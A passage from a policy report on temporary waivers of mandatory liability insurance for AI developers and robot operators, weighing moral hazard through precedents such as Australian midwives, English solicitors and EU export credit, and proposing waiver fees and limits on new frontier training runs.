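| September | The patients claim $60 million, and the old insurer pays because its run-off cover includes accidents in March | The old policy has lapsed, so the patients depend on whatever cash the developer has left |
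| 26 January | The waiver ends. The developer has added $50 million to its trust and meets the lower requirement | The developer has probably failed, moved abroad or obtained a special exemption |

If the developer had not found the last $50 million by January, the regulator would have moved to partial suspension. The developer would have had to stop new training runs and releases, but hospitals and other customers could have kept using the models they already had.

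The rules do not protect everyone. If a new disaster costing $500 million happened between 30 July and the date the developer fills its trust, only $350 million of security would be available. The developer's own cash or a state layer might cover some of the remaining $150 million, and victims would lose the rest. The departing insurer also has to spend three months covering a risk it no longer wants, and the next insurer will include the possibility of having to do the same in its price.

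### Whether a predictable waiver does harm

A firm that expects a waiver has less reason to look for insurance and, if it has few assets, less reason to be careful. The Australian exemption supports this objection. It began in July 2010 and was due to expire in June 2012, but governments extended it several times, according to the Australian Capital Territory's *Health Practitioner Regulation National Law Amendment (Professional Indemnity Insurance) Regulation 2025* (2025). It now ends on 31 December 2026.

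The government invited insurers to offer the cover, but its tender failed, according to the Office of Impact Analysis. The midwives may therefore have had nothing to buy, so the long delay does not prove that they stopped trying. The gap closed only when the government agreed to pay for a wider public scheme, but each extension removed the pressure on ministers to find that money sooner. The Commission similarly extended its Covid-19 finding on export credit, which was first set to expire at the end of 2020, until March 2022.

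English solicitors without new cover had a 90-day deadline instead of an exemption. In the first year of that timetable, 277 firms entered it. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Solicitors Regulation Authority warning over PI cover* reports that 136 had found a policy and 141 had not by the time the SRA wrote to those still looking. Some of the 136 would have found one without the deadline, so the figures cannot show how much it helped. During the pandemic the SRA allowed extensions only if the old insurer agreed, according to Legal Futures' *SRA*. An extension on those terms would not help a firm whose insurer wanted to leave.

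Charging for a waiver would make operators less likely to rely on it. The European Commission makes state export insurers charge more than private ones so that customers return when the market recovers, and for some types of cover the margin must be at least 30%. For the small robot operator whose premium rose from €20,000 to €100,000, a waiver fee of €26,000 would be affordable but higher than its ordinary premium. If 100 operators paid this fee into a fund for victims, the fund would collect €2.6 million a year against expected claims of €2 million. The fund could not fully cover a second €2 million claim in its first year, so the state would have to guarantee it.

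As the market recovered, an operator would still prefer a €26,000 waiver to a €50,000 policy. The supervisor therefore has to end the waiver once a typical firm can buy cover for less than three times its expected claims (€60,000 here), rather than wait for firms to give it up.

A flat fee does not encourage safety, because a careless operator pays as much as a careful one. The waiver should require firms to keep following the safety conditions in their last policy, and the regulator should refuse a waiver to any firm that lost cover because it would not fix a known fault.

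Even if the law didn't provide for waivers, a large AI developer could still expect a rescue like the airlines'. A rescue arranged in a week would probably have fewer conditions than one whose terms legislators had set in advance.

For frontier developers, the waiver could cover existing services but never a new frontier training run. Hospitals would keep access to the software they depend on. The developer would still have a strong reason to find financial security, because its rivals would be training their next models while it waited.
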